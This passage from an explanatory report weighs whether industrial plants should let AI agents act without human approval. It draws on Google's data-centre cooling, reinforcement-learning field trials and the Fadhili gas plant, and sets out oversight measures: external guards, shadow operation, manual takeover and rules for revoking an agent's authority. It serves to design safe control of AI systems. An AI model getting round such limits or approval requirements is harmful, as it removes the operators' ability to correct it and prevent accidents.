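TechTarget describes a 2026 study on industrial AI adoption that is probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026). The researchers interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about how those companies use LLM tools to develop software, not how they operate plants, so the study is only indirect evidence about control rooms.

The researchers placed each company on a scale from 0 (employees use their own tools) to 5 (agents monitor and repair software themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants that help individual engineers. Four were at level 2, where agents do limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one was at level 3, where people coordinate several agents. None had reached level 4 or 5. Four companies had experiments that went beyond their daily use.

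One safety-regulated company had built agents that assessed how severe a malfunction would be and drafted a table of safety requirements, leaving only the final evaluation to a person. The company could not qualify the system for safety work because qualification required documented limits on the system's behaviour, and its answers varied. Across the companies, people trusted human review as a check, but it was also a bottleneck.

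Software developers also have an advantage over plant operators because they can run a program's tests before using it. If developers still need human review, plants have at least as much reason to keep it. The researchers recruited through professional networks and reached people who already knew AI well, so other companies may have adopted even less AI.

### Google's move from advice to control

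Years before LLM agents existed, Google's data centres went from taking advice from software to letting it act. The software uses neural networks that predict energy use and temperature from sensor readings, and is not an LLM.

At first, Google wanted people to stay in charge of each change. Joe Kava, who ran its data centres, said, "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations" in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*. In 2016 the company's system recommended cooling settings for operators to check and apply. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported a 40% cut in the cooling bill.

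Operators learned from the advice, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines. But they found that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether the same savings were possible without manual work (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

The system that replaced it chooses new settings every five minutes, or 96 times in an eight-hour shift. At six minutes per review, checking them all would take 576 minutes, longer than the 480-minute shift. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, said in *Google reveals AI system taking charge of its data centres* (Young, 2018) that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes, but he gave no error counts.

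Under direct control, the software discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits set by the operators. It sends the chosen settings to the data centre, where the local control system also checks them against its own limits. If the software violates a limit, the system switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to the ordinary rules at any time. Google also kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings.

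Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better than the historical level at launch and about 30% better nine months later. These are company figures. They use a different measure from the earlier 40% figure, so they don't show whether direct control saved more than advice.

### Tests in two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from a later project, which tested similar software on the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions score best by observing their results. In this case, the actions that used the least energy scored best.

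The software and the ordinary controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and load, and left out the first two hours after each switch. Under the software, energy use was 9% lower at one site and 13% lower at the other, and the plants stayed within their limits about as often as they did under the ordinary controller.

The project also shows how far software can guarantee safe behaviour. There were 59 limits on the actions themselves, and the software could guarantee those by discarding any action outside them. Another 24 limits applied to later measurements, such as temperatures, which it could only predict. It kept an action only if:

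μ + α · σ ≤ u

Here μ is the predicted measurement, σ is how much the predictions from a group of models vary, α sets the degree of caution, and u is the limit. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7 °C and α is 1. A prediction of 6.5 °C with a σ of 0.3 gives 6.8, so the action passes. With the same prediction and a σ of 0.7, the result is 7.2 and the software rejects the action. The rule offers little protection when all the models are wrong in the same way, for example because a temperature sensor has drifted, as some did during the project.

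*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source establishing it.

### Direct control at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco have applied reinforcement learning to a more hazardous process, the removal of acid gases from natural gas. A liquid called amine absorbs the gases, and steam then drives them out of the liquid. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several software agents control this process directly. They learned to adjust one process and are not LLM agents either, so they cannot read a manual or write a diagnosis.

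According to Yokogawa (2025), engineers first trained and evaluated the agents on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases, section by section, through the existing control system. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the simulator tests covered the agents' behavior near operating limits and that the plant's safety interlocks remained in place.

Yokogawa reports that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and manual intervention fell sharply. The announcement calls these initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way, and doesn't give the period or baseline for the comparison. It also doesn't mention how often operators had to take back control, which would be more useful to a plant deciding whether to copy the arrangement.

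| Deployment | LLM? | What the software may do | What people do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TotalEnergies coker | Product uses language models | Warn and suggest responses | Decide and act | Engineers' accounts; no count of false alerts |
| Evonik distillation | No | Recommend operating conditions | Review and adjust | 6% less steam, before and after |
| Google data centres | No | Change cooling settings within limits | Set limits; can take over | About 30% better, company-reported |
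| Two buildings | No | Change cooling settings within limits | Set limits; can switch it off | 9% and 13% savings, alternating days |
| Fadhili gas plant | No | Control gas treatment directly | Intervene less than before | 10–15% less amine and steam, company-reported |

Each of the three direct controllers works only with measurements and settings in one process, and ordinary controls remain available or in place around it. An LLM agent that diagnoses pumps, reschedules repairs and flags questionable alarm limits has a much wider scope.

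### What approval costs

Waiting for a person to approve an action can use up the warning time the software provides. The 8-minute review of the invented reactor's feed cut would take up most of a 10-minute warning and all of a 5-minute one. At Port Arthur, a review of that length would leave 4 minutes of the average 12-minute warning to shed steam loads.

Approval also reduces savings, because operators apply some recommendations late and others not at all. Suppose software recommends a new steam setting every hour, and following every recommendation immediately would save $1,000 a day. If operators accept 60% of the recommendations and apply each one 20 minutes late, each accepted setting is in effect for 40 minutes of its hour. The plant keeps 0.6 × 40/60, or 40%, of the savings and loses $600 a day, about $219,000 a year. Operators also spend 144 minutes a day on the 24 reviews if each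 takes six minutes.

These losses may still be worth accepting. If removing the review led to one extra $3 million accident every ten years, it would cost an average of $300,000 a year, more than it would save.

People may also stop using the advice. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) warns that operators and technicians will switch off software the first time it produces a false result they can't explain. The plant then pays for an agent it doesn't use and misses its correct warnings.

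### Whether a controller can be safer than a reviewer

Supporters of automatic action argue that requiring approval can also make a plant less safe, because a reviewer with 200 recommendations gets tired, while a controller applies the same limits throughout a night shift. In Anthropic's test, software blocked far more dangerous coding commands than people did. Plants already let control loops make corrections and safety instrumented systems (SIS) trip without anyone approving each action.

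The argument holds only if engineers can verify the limits. Luo and colleagues studied software that controlled 12 settings for cooling water in buildings. They found that building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but had great difficulty listing all such situations in advance. Some combinations of limits left the software with no permitted action.

LLMs make verification harder. A guard outside the agent can restrict it to the same 12 settings and ranges as a conventional controller. But the agent's choices within those ranges depend on text as well as measurements, and Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues cite evidence that LLM tools can respond differently to equivalent requests. Engineers therefore can't test enough inputs to know what it will choose.

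They can instead assume that the agent will choose the worst permitted action at the worst possible time. If the plant can tolerate that, it matters much less whether an LLM or a conventional controller made the choice. The invented reactor's feed range of 7 to 11 tonnes per hour fails this test because it lets the agent increase the feed while the cooling is failing. Permission to make one small cut to the feed might pass.

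### Conditions for widening authority

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, recommends that companies start with a system that only gives advice, prove its reliability by comparing that advice with actual outcomes, and then expand its authority, with a tested way to return to manual control. A plant should do this for one class of action at a time, because a good record on steam settings doesn't show that the system is reliable on pump repairs.

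The proof can begin with shadow operation, in which the agent records what it would do while people decide without seeing its choice. Engineers then look for choices that would have caused harm. If they find none in 299 independent cases, the calculation used for seeded tests lets them claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's choices are harmful. A recommendation made every hour reaches 299 cases in under two weeks, but cases an hour apart are hardly independent, so the trial should continue through startups, hot weather and upsets. A recommendation made twice a month would take more than 12 years to reach 299 cases, so engineers would have to test it mainly in a simulator.

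Shadow operation also cannot show what the agent's action would have caused, because it records only what followed the operator's action. Luo and colleagues met a related problem when they trained models on records from the ordinary controller. The controller had repeated the same actions so often that the models predicted from the plant's state alone, without using the actions. A plant therefore also needs a short live trial, with an operator watching and only small changes allowed.

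Before that trial, the plant should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Can an operator undo the action before it causes harm, including in an upset?
- Does software outside the agent enforce limits on the size, direction, number and duration of the changes?
- Would the SIS still protect the process if the action were wrong, without relying on the agent or its data?
- Have operators practised taking over and running the process by hand?

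The last question needs a test on the real plant. In the building trials, control switched from one controller to another every day, which regularly tested the handover. The researchers excluded two hours of data after each switch because the previous controller's effects persisted. Stopping an agent likewise doesn't return the process to its earlier state, so an operator who takes over has to deal with the effects of the agent's actions.

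The plant also has to decide in advance when the agent loses its authority to take a class of action without approval. Software should automatically restore the approval requirement after a breached limit, a safety instrumented system (SIS) trip, a conflict between instruments or a failed test of manual control. Any operator should be able to restore it too, without giving a reason. Returning the authority to the agent should require the same review as granting it did.

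An agent should also lose its authority to act when its language model is replaced, because the shadow results apply only to the old model. One company in the adoption study needed earlier model versions to remain available so that it could reproduce its results, and had to arrange this by contract when it used outside suppliers. A plant that lets an agent act should have a similar clause, or be ready to return to human approval when its supplier retires the model.

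### Applying the conditions to the reactor

| Condition | (a) Cut feed by 8% | (b) Replace bearing on day 3 | (c) Raise alarm limit by 3 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from shadow operation | Too few cases; simulator can help | Can compare dates with planners' choices | Too few cases, each different |
| Reversible | Yes, if cooling is normal | Only until the crew opens the pump | Setting yes, lost response time no |
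| Enforceable limits | Yes, after a correction | Partly; some facts need a field check | Any increase weakens a protection |
| Independent SIS | Yes | Yes, but the reactor loses its backup pump | Yes, but with less warning before a trip |
| Return to manual | Operator takes over the feed | Planner cancels the job | Someone has to notice and restore it |
| Result | Smaller cut can be automatic | Software prepares, planner releases | Stays with MOC |

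Recommendation (a) is the best candidate for automatic action, but the 8% feed cut the agent proposed would overheat the new feed pump. Once engineers have corrected the recorded minimum feed to 9.5 tonnes per hour, the plant can let the software make one cut of up to 5%, from 10 to 9.5, for at most four hours. If the effect is proportional, a 5% cut would lower the simulated peak from 105 °C to about 102 °C, compared with 100 °C for the 8% cut.

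An unnecessary cut would then reduce the feed by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 tonnes. The more serious risk is that the cut is too small, for example when the flow meter has drifted, and that operators relax because the software has already acted. The software should therefore alert operators every time it cuts the feed and leave the alarms as they are. The cut may not need an LLM. Engineers could write a fixed rule that reduces the feed when the flow or outlet temperature indicates weak cooling, and test it like any other control logic. The agent could stay advisory and explain the likely cause.

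For (b), the planner should release the work order. Automatic release would save the planner a few minutes on a job that is three days away, but it would remove the person who asks whether anyone has run the standby pump. Software can still propose the date, reserve the bearing and request a test of the standby pump, since people can easily cancel all of these.

Recommendation (c) should not become automatic, however good the agent's record on other actions, because it weakens a warning and benefits from the slower MOC review. The plant should also leave alarm limits out of the guard's list of permitted changes, so that a later extension of the agent's authority doesn't include them by accident.
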